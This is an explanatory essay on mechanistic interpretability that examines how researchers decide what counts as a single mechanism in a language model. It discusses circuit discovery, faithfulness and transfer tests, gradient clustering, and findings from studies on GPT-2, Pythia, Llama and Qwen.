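# What counts as one mechanism in a neural network when no behaviour defines it

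## How a chosen behaviour normally settles what one mechanism is

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, observes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore look for mechanisms in the trained network. They use "mechanism" to mean a part of the learned computation that they treat as one unit when they explain what the network does.

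Individuation is the philosopher's word for deciding what counts as one thing of a kind, and therefore whether two cases are the same thing or two different things. In most published work, the question of what counts as one mechanism hardly comes up, because the researcher starts from a chosen behaviour, meaning a pattern of inputs and outputs such as finishing a sentence with the right name. The mechanism is then whatever part of the network produces that pattern. Task-agnostic methods look for mechanisms without first choosing a behaviour, so their designers have to settle the question in some other way.

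### Some vocabulary

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that afterwards stay fixed whatever the input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that much of this research uses, has about 124 million of them. *Activations* are the intermediate results the network computes between input and output, so they differ from input to input. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its *loss* measures how bad the prediction was. The loss is low if the model gave high probability to the token that came next. The *gradient* of the loss is the rate at which the loss would change with a small change to each parameter, and training consists of many small changes in the direction that lowers the loss. In *ablation*, a researcher overwrites some of a trained network's activations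 with uninformative values and observes the effect on the output.

Researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a neural network, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but these records are not already divided into mechanisms.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one MLP block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Every head and block adds its output to a running total that all later ones take as input, so each has a connection, or *edge*, to everything downstream. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov count 32,491 edges in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). A *circuit* is a small subgraph of these components and edges that reproduces most of the network's performance on a set of samples. A *sample* is one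 prediction to explain, consisting of a token and the text before it.

### Finding a circuit for one behaviour

The standard example is indirect object identification. A competent reader completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this behaviour because it is linguistically meaningful and because a simple procedure would produce it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They traced the circuit largely by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, later described the workflow that this and similar studies had followed and automated its last step, the search for the circuit.

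The process begins with a dataset of sentences that show the behaviour, which Wang and colleagues built by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each sentence also needs a counterpart in which the behaviour is absent. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely continuations. The usual measure is the logit difference, the raw score the network gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

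Researchers then score each edge on each sample. The direct way is to run the network on the original sentence, swap in the activation from the altered sentence on that one edge, and measure how far the logit difference drops. This is slow with 32,491 edges, so researchers often estimate the effect instead. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the estimate is the change in *u*'s output between the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to *v*'s input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The estimate fails where the gradient is near zero at the original sentence, and Hanna and colleagues fix this by averaging the gradient over five blends of the original and altered inputs.

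The researcher then averages each edge's scores over all the samples, which leaves a single number per edge, ranks the edges, and keeps the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness on sentences held back for testing. According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the target is generally 80% or more. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85% with 1–2% of the edges, so roughly 325 to 650 of them. Faithfulness has a formula:

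f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of performance, the average logit difference, and G is the full network. C is the circuit, run in practice as the full network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A circuit that does no better than the empty circuit scores 0, and one that matches the full network scores 1. For indirect object identification, m(∅) is close to zero because the altered sentences leave the two names about even. If m(G) is 3.56, a circuit therefore needs a logit difference of about 2.85 to score 0.8. The score can fall below 0, or rise above 1 if the circuit does better than the full network.

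### What the researcher has decided before the search starts

*MechRL* (2026), which attempts to have AI agents search for mechanisms, treats the behaviour, dataset, metric and level of detail as choices made once per behaviour, and the search as the laborious part. But those choices settle much of what counts as one mechanism before the search begins.

The fifteen templates count as instances of one behaviour because somebody wrote them that way. Most studies do not distinguish sentences that put Mary first from those that put John first, yet *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports subtle differences between the circuits for the two orders. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the circuit of Wang and colleagues scores systematically higher when John comes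 first, and that scores for single sentences vary widely, with an interquartile range of up to 50%. Averaging over the dataset hides this variation. Rai and colleagues call the whole workflow hypothesis-driven because averaging treats every sample as a case of the same computation. No step tests that assumption, and the procedure can return only one circuit, even though their evidence suggests that one dataset can hold several mechanisms.

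The altered sentences determine which contrast matters. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes information about *which* name should come next but preserves the information that *some* name should, so the circuit need not include any machinery that recognises the need for a name. Miller and colleagues advise overwriting activations with zeros instead if that machinery should be included.

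Miller and colleagues give a cleaner case, a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one of its edges only for the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the edge's activations with those from another input changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Zeroing the edge removes the position information, so the edge is included. Both answers are valid, and Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit, because the ablation is part of what defines the task.

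The measure of success makes a similar difference. GPT-2 small almost always ranks the right name above the wrong one, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. "Prefers Mary to John" and "says Mary" are thus different behaviours on the same sentences, and there is no reason to assume they have the same circuit. Wang and colleagues also found heads that consistently reduce the model's preference for the right name. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have used faithfulness both to find the parts that help performance and to find every part with a strong effect, including harmful ones. The opposing heads belong to the circuit only under the second aim.

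The chosen behaviour also helps settle when to stop adding parts. The 80% threshold is a convention, and Mueller and colleagues avoid it by scoring a method across ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. But the percentage is measured against the behaviour, so it couldn't be defined without one. Even with a behaviour, it can be unclear which parts belong in the circuit. Some heads in GPT-2 small start copying the right name to the output only when a researcher ablates the heads that normally do so. Wang and colleagues include these backups in their 26-head circuit, but someone interested only in the undisturbed network could reasonably leave them out.

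A behaviour still leaves some questions open, such as whether to describe the network in heads or in single neurons. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models and found that circuits with clearly different edges seemed to carry out the same computation. They use "circuit" as a working term whose extent depends on the method. But because they had chosen a task, they could at least run each circuit on the other samples and check whether it still did the task.

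### Two questions that remain when the behaviour goes

Suppose a researcher has only a few thousand tokens of ordinary text and a model that predicts them, with no templates, no altered sentences, and no pair of right and wrong answers. Two questions that the choice of behaviour used to settle are now open.

The *grouping question* is which samples the same mechanism handles. The sentence about Mary might be grouped with other sentences about giving, all sentences that call for a name, or any passage where the next word has already appeared.

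The *boundary question* is which parts of the network make up one mechanism. The circuit of Wang and colleagues includes induction heads, which earlier work had identified as heads that continue repeated sequences (after seeing A followed by B, they predict B after the next A). We can count these heads as part of the name-finding mechanism or as a separate mechanism that it uses. A researcher studying indirect object identification does not have to choose, because the heads contribute to the logit difference and that is enough to include them.

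Answering either question would make the other much easier to answer. Researchers could run ordinary circuit discovery on each group of samples if they knew the groups, or sort the samples by which parts the network uses to process them if they knew the parts. A method that starts with neither needs some other standard for what counts as the same mechanism. Some philosophers would doubt that such a standard exists, because they hold that every mechanism is a mechanism *for* some phenomenon.

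Three standards are in competition:

- **Shared computation:** two samples fall under one mechanism when the same components and connections contribute to both predictions.
- **Shared parameters:** they do so when both predictions depend on the same learned weights.
- **Shared data:** they do so when the same training examples taught the network to make both predictions.

These need not agree. For example, an attention head contains many weights, so two samples can use the same head but depend on different weights within it.

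### The conjecture that made the search look feasible

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues noted that a few researchers had explained everything a small model did on its training distribution, but called this intractable for language models, "hence the focus on individual tasks". *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless offered a reason to think that a whole language model might be divisible into countable pieces.

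They were after something else, a puzzle about scale. As models grow, their average loss falls along a smooth power law, yet particular abilities sometimes appear quite suddenly. The *quantization hypothesis* would explain both. It has three parts:

1. Many natural prediction problems break down into an enumerable set of skills or pieces of knowledge, the *quanta*. A model has either learned a given quantum or not, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
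2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which puts them in a natural order. Well-trained networks learn them in that order, and the effect of scale is simply to add more.
3. The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

The chance that a random sample uses the *k*-th quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive α. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from *b* to *a* on the samples that use it. Then a model that has learned the first *n* quanta has an average loss that exceeds *a* by the sum of the contributions from the remaining quanta, which is proportional to n^−α. The average loss therefore declines smoothly even though the model learns each quantum abruptly. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to the size of the network, which gives the familiar scaling law. Training data can also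 limit *n*. If a network needs some threshold number of examples that use a quantum before it learns that quantum, it needs larger datasets to learn rarer quanta.

Michaud and colleagues built a toy problem to these specifications, with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to compute the parity of a different set of three bits. Small networks learned the subtasks one by one, roughly from the most frequent to the rarest. The loss on each subtask dropped suddenly, while the average loss fell along a power law. This shows that the explanation can work for data with the right structure, but not that ordinary language has it.

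If it does, both questions have answers to discover. Samples belong together when they use the same quantum, which Michaud and colleagues define as "an indivisible computational module". Understanding a network would reduce to listing its quanta, and they first tried to do this by clustering samples with similar gradients. However, their definition treats skills and modules as the same thing. A skill is something a model can do, whatever implements it, while a module is a piece of the network. The definition therefore also assumes that each skill is implemented by exactly one module.

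The derivation also assumes that every sample is *monogenic*, meaning that its prediction depends on a single quantum. *Polygenic* samples depend on several. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens across Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. On some tokens, the loss fell all at once at a particular model size. On most, it fell at several sizes, which suggests that most of language is polygenic, if the hypothesis is true at all. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

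## Grouping samples by shared computation

The standard of shared computation groups two samples when the same parts of the network play the same causal role in both. The main difficulty is establishing that the role is the same. If ablating a head changes the output on two samples, the head matters to both, but it may matter for different reasons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance from causal role and illustrates the difference with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region of a finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, whereas a permanent lesion to the region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden loss disrupts circuits further downstream, so the effect of silencing is a poor guide to what the region itself contributes. Ablation in a neural network has a similar problem, because later components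 partly compensate for a missing head, and the amount of compensation varies from input to input.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. The structural test is whether circuit discovery selects the same edges for both groups of samples. The functional test is whether the circuit found on each group also works on the other.

### Measuring overlap and transfer

The usual measure of structural similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

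J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no common edge score 0. Two circuits of equal size that share three quarters of their edges score only 0.6. Rai and colleagues give two reference points for circuits made of the top 5% of edges. Two random selections of that size score 0.026, and two circuits found on separate halves of the same dataset score 0.58. Even repeating the same search on the same kind of sample therefore gives a score well below 1.

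For transfer, a researcher finds a circuit Cᵢ on one group of samples and a circuit Cⱼ on another, then runs both on held-out samples from the second group, Dⱼ. The shortfall is

Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

where f is faithfulness. Both terms use the same test samples, so a group that is simply harder does not produce a shortfall by itself. Swapping i and j gives the result in the other direction, which can be different.

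### A faithful circuit that combines two tasks

Rai and colleagues began with samples that they had reason to think a model processes differently. They used four tasks: indirect object identification, addition, the completion of repeated sequences, and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box (a key in box D, a rose in box C) and the model must say what one of the boxes contains. For each pair of tasks they searched for a circuit on 600 samples, either all from one task or half from each, and kept the top 5% of edges. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, addition and entity binding gave these results:

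| Samples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits are nearly useless on each other's samples, and one of them does worse than the empty circuit. The circuit from the mixture is at least as faithful to each task as that task's own circuit. Someone who saw only its high faithfulness scores on the two tasks could easily take it for a mechanism that the tasks share.

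The mixed circuit's edges suggest that it combines parts of the two single-task circuits. Of these edges, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% to the addition circuit only, 55% to the entity-binding circuit only, and 2% to neither. Averaging can produce this combination because an edge that matters a great deal to addition but not at all to entity binding keeps half its score in an even mixture, which can still put it well ahead of the many edges that matter to neither task. The 5% budget also has room for many edges that addition doesn't need. Only 43% of the mixed circuit's edges are in the addition circuit, yet it performs addition just as well. Two circuits can therefore share most of what a task needs even if many of their edges differ.

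The mixture does not have to be even. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated one once indirect object identification supplied 30% of the samples. The effect also appeared in GPT-2 small when Rai and colleagues swapped the activation on each edge directly instead of estimating its effect from gradients. It held in all ten combinations of model and task pair that they tested with the averaged-gradient method of Hanna and colleagues, and in seven of nine with a cruder gradient estimate. One of the two exceptions was the pair in the table, for which the cruder estimate produced a mixed circuit that scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues accordingly claim that circuit discovery *can* merge mechanisms and that faithfulness scores do not reveal when it does, but they do not claim that every mixture has this result.

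### Variants of a single task

The samples of a single task may already form a mixture. This is a more realistic worry than mixing addition with entity binding, which few researchers would do by accident. To test for it, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, each with its own discovery and test samples. Some variants changed the complexity (three names instead of two), some the syntax (passive instead of active) and some the vocabulary ("Person X" and "Person Y" instead of Mary and John). They compared variants that differed in only one respect, which gave 136 pairs across Llama, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

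They counted transfer as failed when the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' noise floors. To find each variant's floor, they drew two random resamples of the test set, recorded the difference in the circuit's faithfulness between them, and repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the 95th percentile of these differences. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, although some floors in entity binding were as high as 21.9.

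| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs in the last column as their strongest evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. Three of the seven, one in each model, involve replacing names with letters in indirect object identification. A fourth, in Llama, pairs sentences that have three names with sentences that have an extra filler clause. The other three are in entity binding and involve questions about the last of eight boxes.

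The totals depend heavily on the choice of variants. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs because it has eight box positions and seven list lengths to compare with one another. Of the 35 pairs from the other three tasks, 15 transfer both ways, 16 transfer one way and 4 transfer neither way.

Exceeding the noise floor also shows only that a shortfall is detectable, not that it is large. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth box position recovers 92% of the model's performance on the fourth position, where the dedicated circuit recovers 98%. That counts as a failure because the shortfall of 5.9 points exceeds the floor of 5.3, yet most studies would accept a circuit with 92% faithfulness. Both transferred circuits fall below the conventional 80% in only four of the seven pairs, and in one of those four they reach 78% and 79%. The clearest case is GPT-2 small with names and letters.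 The circuit for names scores 56% on letters, where the dedicated circuit scores 83%, and the circuit for letters scores 60% on names, where the dedicated circuit scores 73%. These results are decent evidence that a single task can involve more than one mechanism, but they come from a handful of pairs.

Overlap would have been a bad substitute for these tests. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, so it doesn't separate the last two groups. Overlap is even more misleading for addition. Llama's circuits for sums in digits and sums in words have a Jaccard index of 0.35, lower than six of the seven pairs that fail both ways. But the digit circuit scores 1.00 on sums in words, and the word circuit scores 0.90 on sums in digits, where the digit circuit itself scores 0.93.

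### Sorting the samples before the search

If averaging over unlike samples is the problem, an obvious remedy is to separate the samples first. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery, and their version of it works as follows:

1. Score every edge on every sample, as in ordinary circuit discovery, but keep each sample's scores as a separate list.
2. For each sample, find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs, and record every edge simply as in or out.
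3. Compress each list, which has roughly ten thousand entries for GPT-2 small and a million for Llama, to 20 numbers that preserve as much of the variation between samples as possible.
4. Sort the samples into *k* clusters by their distance from *k* central points. A statistical rule chooses *k* by comparing how tight the clusters are with what random data would give.
5. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each cluster.

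The procedure uses no labels for task or variant. Given a mixture of indirect object identification and sequence completion samples in GPT-2 small, it returned seven clusters, each containing samples from only one task. The clusters for indirect object identification also followed the variants to some extent, with separate ones for two names, three names and letters. Circuits from the sequence-completion clusters were highly faithful on that task and scored near zero on almost all samples of the other, and the reverse was true of circuits from the indirect object identification clusters. When Rai and colleagues divided the same samples at random, the circuits showed no such pattern.

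Results were weaker within a single task. The statistical rule typically returned ten clusters when there were two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues set *k* to the number of variants. With this help, the method kept the variants apart in all seven pairs that transfer in neither direction. The circuits divided the test samples cleanly between them in four of those pairs and partially in one more, while random division produced a boundary in two of the seven. For pairs that transfer in one or both directions, clustering was not consistently better than chance.

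Rai and colleagues rightly call the clusters hypotheses. The method assumes that edge scores reflect the mechanism, and the outcome depends on technical choices. With Qwen, for instance, four versions of the clustering divided the same samples into 7 to 13 groups. Testing how well a cluster's circuit transfers can then support or undermine the hypothesis that its samples belong together. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion samples fell into three clusters, but circuits for all the variants of that task transfer to one another, and the faithfulness scores give no evidence of three mechanisms.

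The procedure also depends partly on a chosen behaviour, because its edge scores require altered prompts and wrong answers. Researchers specified these for each task, and ordinary text does not provide them.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying rule

Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that many circuits can express one mechanism, the reverse of Rai and colleagues' warning that one circuit can hide several. They chose a copying task in which the rule stays the same and only the frequency of the words changes. The prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again, and the model should produce the sixth. In any one prompt, all the words are about equally common in the Pythia models' training text. The task used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control condition that drew on all four.

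They extracted circuits with the method of Conmy and colleagues, which deletes an edge whenever overwriting it barely changes the model's output. They ran it on five Pythia models under five conditions, with three fresh sets of prompts for each, and got 75 circuits.

These circuits look structurally specialised. In all five models, two circuits from the same band overlap more than two from different bands. The difference in Jaccard index is small (0.013 to 0.032) but statistically reliable. Circuits for rarer words are also larger in every model except the smallest. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the circuits retain 3.2% of the network's edges for the rarest band and 2.5% for the most common. From this evidence alone, a researcher might well report that the network copies rare words by a different mechanism.

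The circuits differ little in function, however. In the largest model, a circuit gets the right answer 88% of the time on its own band and 86% on the others, and the difference is just as small in the other four models. Much of the structural variation is noise from the search. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the extraction in the largest model with new words from the same band, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet circuits from repeated extractions were interchangeable in all five models, with accuracy on one another's samples between 0.990 and 1.017 times the original.

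Comparing these numbers with those of Rai and colleagues shows that overlap alone is weak evidence of whether circuits do the same job. Circuits from different bands in the largest Pythia model have an average Jaccard index of 0.366 and do the same job, while circuits for names and letters in Qwen have an index of 0.39 and fail on each other's samples. The studies used different search methods and circuit sizes, so the values are not strictly comparable, but no threshold on the index could classify both cases correctly.

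If the circuits do the same job, they should have something in common. The edges that appear in all five conditions retain, on their own, 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Using all edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap to the full circuit's accuracy in every model above the smallest. The edges shared by all five conditions include most of the known copying machinery, in which induction heads use the output of heads that attend to the previous token.

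Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the edges that differ between bands by adding each band's own edges to the fully shared core and measuring how much accuracy improved. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band that supplied the edges and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In the smallest model, 81% carried over.

This test may be weaker evidence than it appears. They define a band's own edges as those found only in that condition, and elsewhere they attribute almost none of the gap between the shared core and the full circuit to such edges. Yet in all five models, the gains from adding a band's own edges equal that whole gap. The added edges may therefore have included some that several bands share, and it would be unsurprising if those helped everywhere.

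A better test bypasses the circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the network's internal state at the last position of one prompt into another prompt. In the four larger models, the output then switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band. This test is closer to the original criterion than transfer is, because it shows that the computation's intermediate result can be used in either context.

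They call the whole pattern *phantom specialization*, meaning that different circuits perform the same computation. One real difference is that predictions of rare words settle later, 78–90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61–72% for common words. Whether a computation that finishes later is still the same one depends partly on the definition, and a transfer test does not count the delay as a difference.

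### How much the negative result can support

The result depends on how strictly one evaluates a circuit. Suppose the search keeps one of a head's fifty outgoing edges. *Edge-level* evaluation preserves that edge and ablates the other forty-nine. *Source-level* evaluation preserves all fifty, because the head is the source of at least one selected edge. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate whole components this way. In their largest model, source-level evaluation raises the accuracy of the fully shared core from about 0.12 to about 0.97. A circuit that lacks most of what it needs can therefore appear almost complete, and transfer tests at this level would be far too easy to pass.

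Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked whether their tests would detect a real difference. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a token from earlier in the prompt or to ignore the prompt and recall an answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLP blocks damaged only the recall, which confirmed that the models used different parts of the network for each rule.

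The same procedure then detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This shows that the procedure can detect at least some differences, but the test case was easy because the models were tiny and trained for the purpose, and the rules ran through different kinds of component. Competing mechanisms in a large language model may be much harder to tell apart.

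A small amount of real specialisation remains possible. Bayat Makou and colleagues had 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect, only for accuracy advantages on a circuit's own band of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. Their test of added edges did find an advantage of 0.016 to 0.029, which was statistically significant in all five models. They attribute it to their way of ablating edges, because it disappears when they overwrite activations with zeros. But zeros reduce the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which leaves hardly any room for an advantage to show. When they used average activations instead, the advantage in those three models grew to between 0.05 and 0.07, although it was no longer significant.

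The main finding held on a second task, in which the model chose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject whose frequency varied. Transfer was again high, and only one of the five models had a significant advantage (0.019) on the circuit's own band.

### Prompts that look nothing alike

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that demonstrate it, a more drastic change than one in word frequency. For example, "The capital city of Japan is" calls for the same answer as a list of countries with their capitals that ends with "Japan:". But models can perform very differently on such prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at naming antonyms varied by a factor of four with the style and wording of the prompt.

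Yang and colleagues translated the output of each attention head into the words it most favours. Some heads favoured words that describe the task, such as "cities" for a question about capitals or "opposite" for a question about antonyms. They call these *lexical task heads*. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads were common to both styles of prompt, instructions and examples. The threshold was fairly low, since a head qualified if, on at least 10% of the prompts in a style, one of its ten most favoured words was on a prepared list for the task. Earlier work on a different kind of task representation found mostly separate heads for instructions and examples, so the two styles may share some stages of the computation and not others.

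Yang and colleagues then ran an experiment that matters more than the overlap. They recorded the heads' average activations on one style of prompt and inserted them, at increased strength, into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which gives no indication of the task. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whichever style the activations came from. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks share some of these heads. The same head can do different work in different tasks. One in layer 16 favours "cities" when the question is about capitals and "companies" when it is about manufacturers.

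The structural test can therefore give the wrong answer in both directions. Copying circuits that share few edges can carry out the same computation, and a single head can carry out two different ones. The experiments with prompts also suggest that a mechanism can vary in strength, so the model may use the same mechanism when it fails as when it succeeds, only more weakly. Lexical task heads had stronger outputs on prompts that the model answered correctly, and when Yang and colleagues strengthened them on failed prompts, some of the answers became correct.

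### What a one-way transfer means

Transfer is better evidence than overlap, and Rai and colleagues and Bayat Makou and colleagues both base their conclusions on it. But the most common outcome among the variants, in 86 of 136 pairs, was that one circuit worked on the other's samples but not the reverse. Rai and colleagues say this could mean either that one mechanism includes the other or that the two are distinct and partly overlap.

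Some cases fit inclusion well. In Llama, the circuit for sentences with three names scores 0.98 on sentences with two, higher than the circuit for two names does. The circuit for two names scores only 0.57 on sentences with three. Tracking three names plausibly requires everything that tracking two does, and something more.

Circuit size could also produce this pattern. In the copying task, circuits for rarer words work better on common words than circuits for common words work on rarer ones, by 5 to 20 percentage points. The circuits for rarer words are also larger in most of the models and tend to contain the edges of the smaller circuits. On the agreement task, where circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry in copying probably reflects circuit size. Rai and colleagues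 avoid this problem by giving every circuit the same number of edges, but then no circuit can strictly contain another, so their edge sets cannot show inclusion.

A poor circuit can also produce one-way results. Qwen's circuit for entity binding with three boxes recovers only 41% of the model's performance on its own samples. It falls short on all six other list lengths, while the circuits for those lengths all do better on three boxes than it does. These six one-way results most likely arose because the search for the three-box circuit went badly.

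Running only the edges that two circuits share can fail to distinguish inclusion from partial overlap. If one mechanism includes the other, the shared edges should be enough for the simpler samples. But in the copying experiments, the edges common to all five conditions retained just 14% of the accuracy in the largest model, although the full circuits were interchangeable. When a network can do part of a task by several routes, different searches keep different routes, so the edges they share contain no complete route.

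### Why no score certifies a single mechanism

The faithfulness score does not penalize a circuit for containing a second mechanism. The full network, which contains every mechanism, has a perfect score. Requiring a small circuit helps somewhat, but the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding was no larger than the single-task circuits.

Two groups of samples can pass the transfer test in both directions even when each group combines two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues divided their two-task mixture at random, every group contained both tasks, and the circuits stayed faithful on each other's samples. Passing the test can therefore show that two groups need the same parts of the network, but not that either group is uniform. To challenge a group's uniformity, a researcher has to find a way of dividing it so that the resulting circuits fail on each other's samples. A thousand samples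 can be divided in far too many ways to try them all, so methods that propose promising divisions are useful even when their clusters are unreliable. Failing to find such a division gives some support to the claim that there is one mechanism, and a more thorough search gives stronger support.

Redundancy is a more basic difficulty. Bayat Makou and colleagues give three reasons why circuits for the same behaviour might differ. The search may be unstable, several small subgraphs may be equally adequate, or the network may contain several independent pathways that each produce the behaviour. Their results directly support the first two explanations but are only compatible with the third. When they ablated each of 75 copying circuits separately and left the rest of the network intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of them and to less than 0.5% for the other six. No complete second pathway seems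 to exist outside any of these circuits, which suggests that the circuits share a common core and differ in the routes around it.

If a network had two independent pathways, the original definition and the transfer test could give different numbers of mechanisms. Samples that used different pathways would not depend on the same parts, so they would involve two mechanisms under the original definition. But a circuit built around either pathway could work on all the samples, which would then count as sharing one mechanism under the transfer test. Relying on transfer therefore drops the requirement that the same parts do the work.

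A shared algorithm may be the better standard for what counts as one mechanism. Hu and colleagues point to studies in which a network's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. They suggest that what is stable enough to explain may lie above the level of individual components. On that view, copying is one mechanism because one algorithm describes it, whichever edges are involved.

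This works only if the algorithm is unique, and in 2025 Méloux and colleagues found that it need not be. As Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the work, Méloux's team trained small networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output, so that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. They tried both finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

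## Grouping by shared parameters

Several algorithms may describe a network equally well, but the network has only one set of weights. The standard of shared parameters therefore defines a mechanism as a part of the weights, and two samples share a mechanism if the network's predictions on both depend on that part. Researchers can apply this standard to ordinary text because it requires no altered prompts. A part of the weights could be a small fraction of one attention head or a pattern that runs through several heads or layers, so this standard allows boundaries between mechanisms that can't be expressed in a circuit of heads and edges.

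Researchers have tried to apply the standard in two ways. One is to compare the gradients of different samples without identifying parts within the weights. The other is to divide the weights into parts and work out which parts each sample needs.

### Comparing gradients

Michaud and colleagues used gradients in 2023 to look for the quanta of a small language model. If the model uses the same module for two predictions, they reasoned, the two gradients may be similar for the weights inside that module and close to zero for irrelevant weights. Their algorithm, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, works as follows:

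1. For each sample, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the attention and MLP layers, and join the results into one long vector.
2. Scale every vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
3. Multiply each pair of vectors together to get their cosine similarity *c*, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.
4. Convert this to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(*c*)/π, which runs from 0 to 1. Perpendicular gradients score 0.5.
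5. Apply spectral clustering, which treats the samples as a web of points joined by links of different strengths and divides it so that the strong links fall mostly within groups.

The algorithm takes a lot of compute, so the researchers applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embedding layers. They left out the gradients of the embedding layers, which convert tokens to activations and back, because those gradients might reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the correct token a probability above 90%.

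With 400 clusters, many had a recognisable theme. In most, the model predicted the same token every time, usually for a consistent reason. A few followed a more abstract rule. One consisted of numbered sequences in which the model had to supply the next number, so the predicted tokens differed. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a" and another contained nouns that had already appeared in the story.

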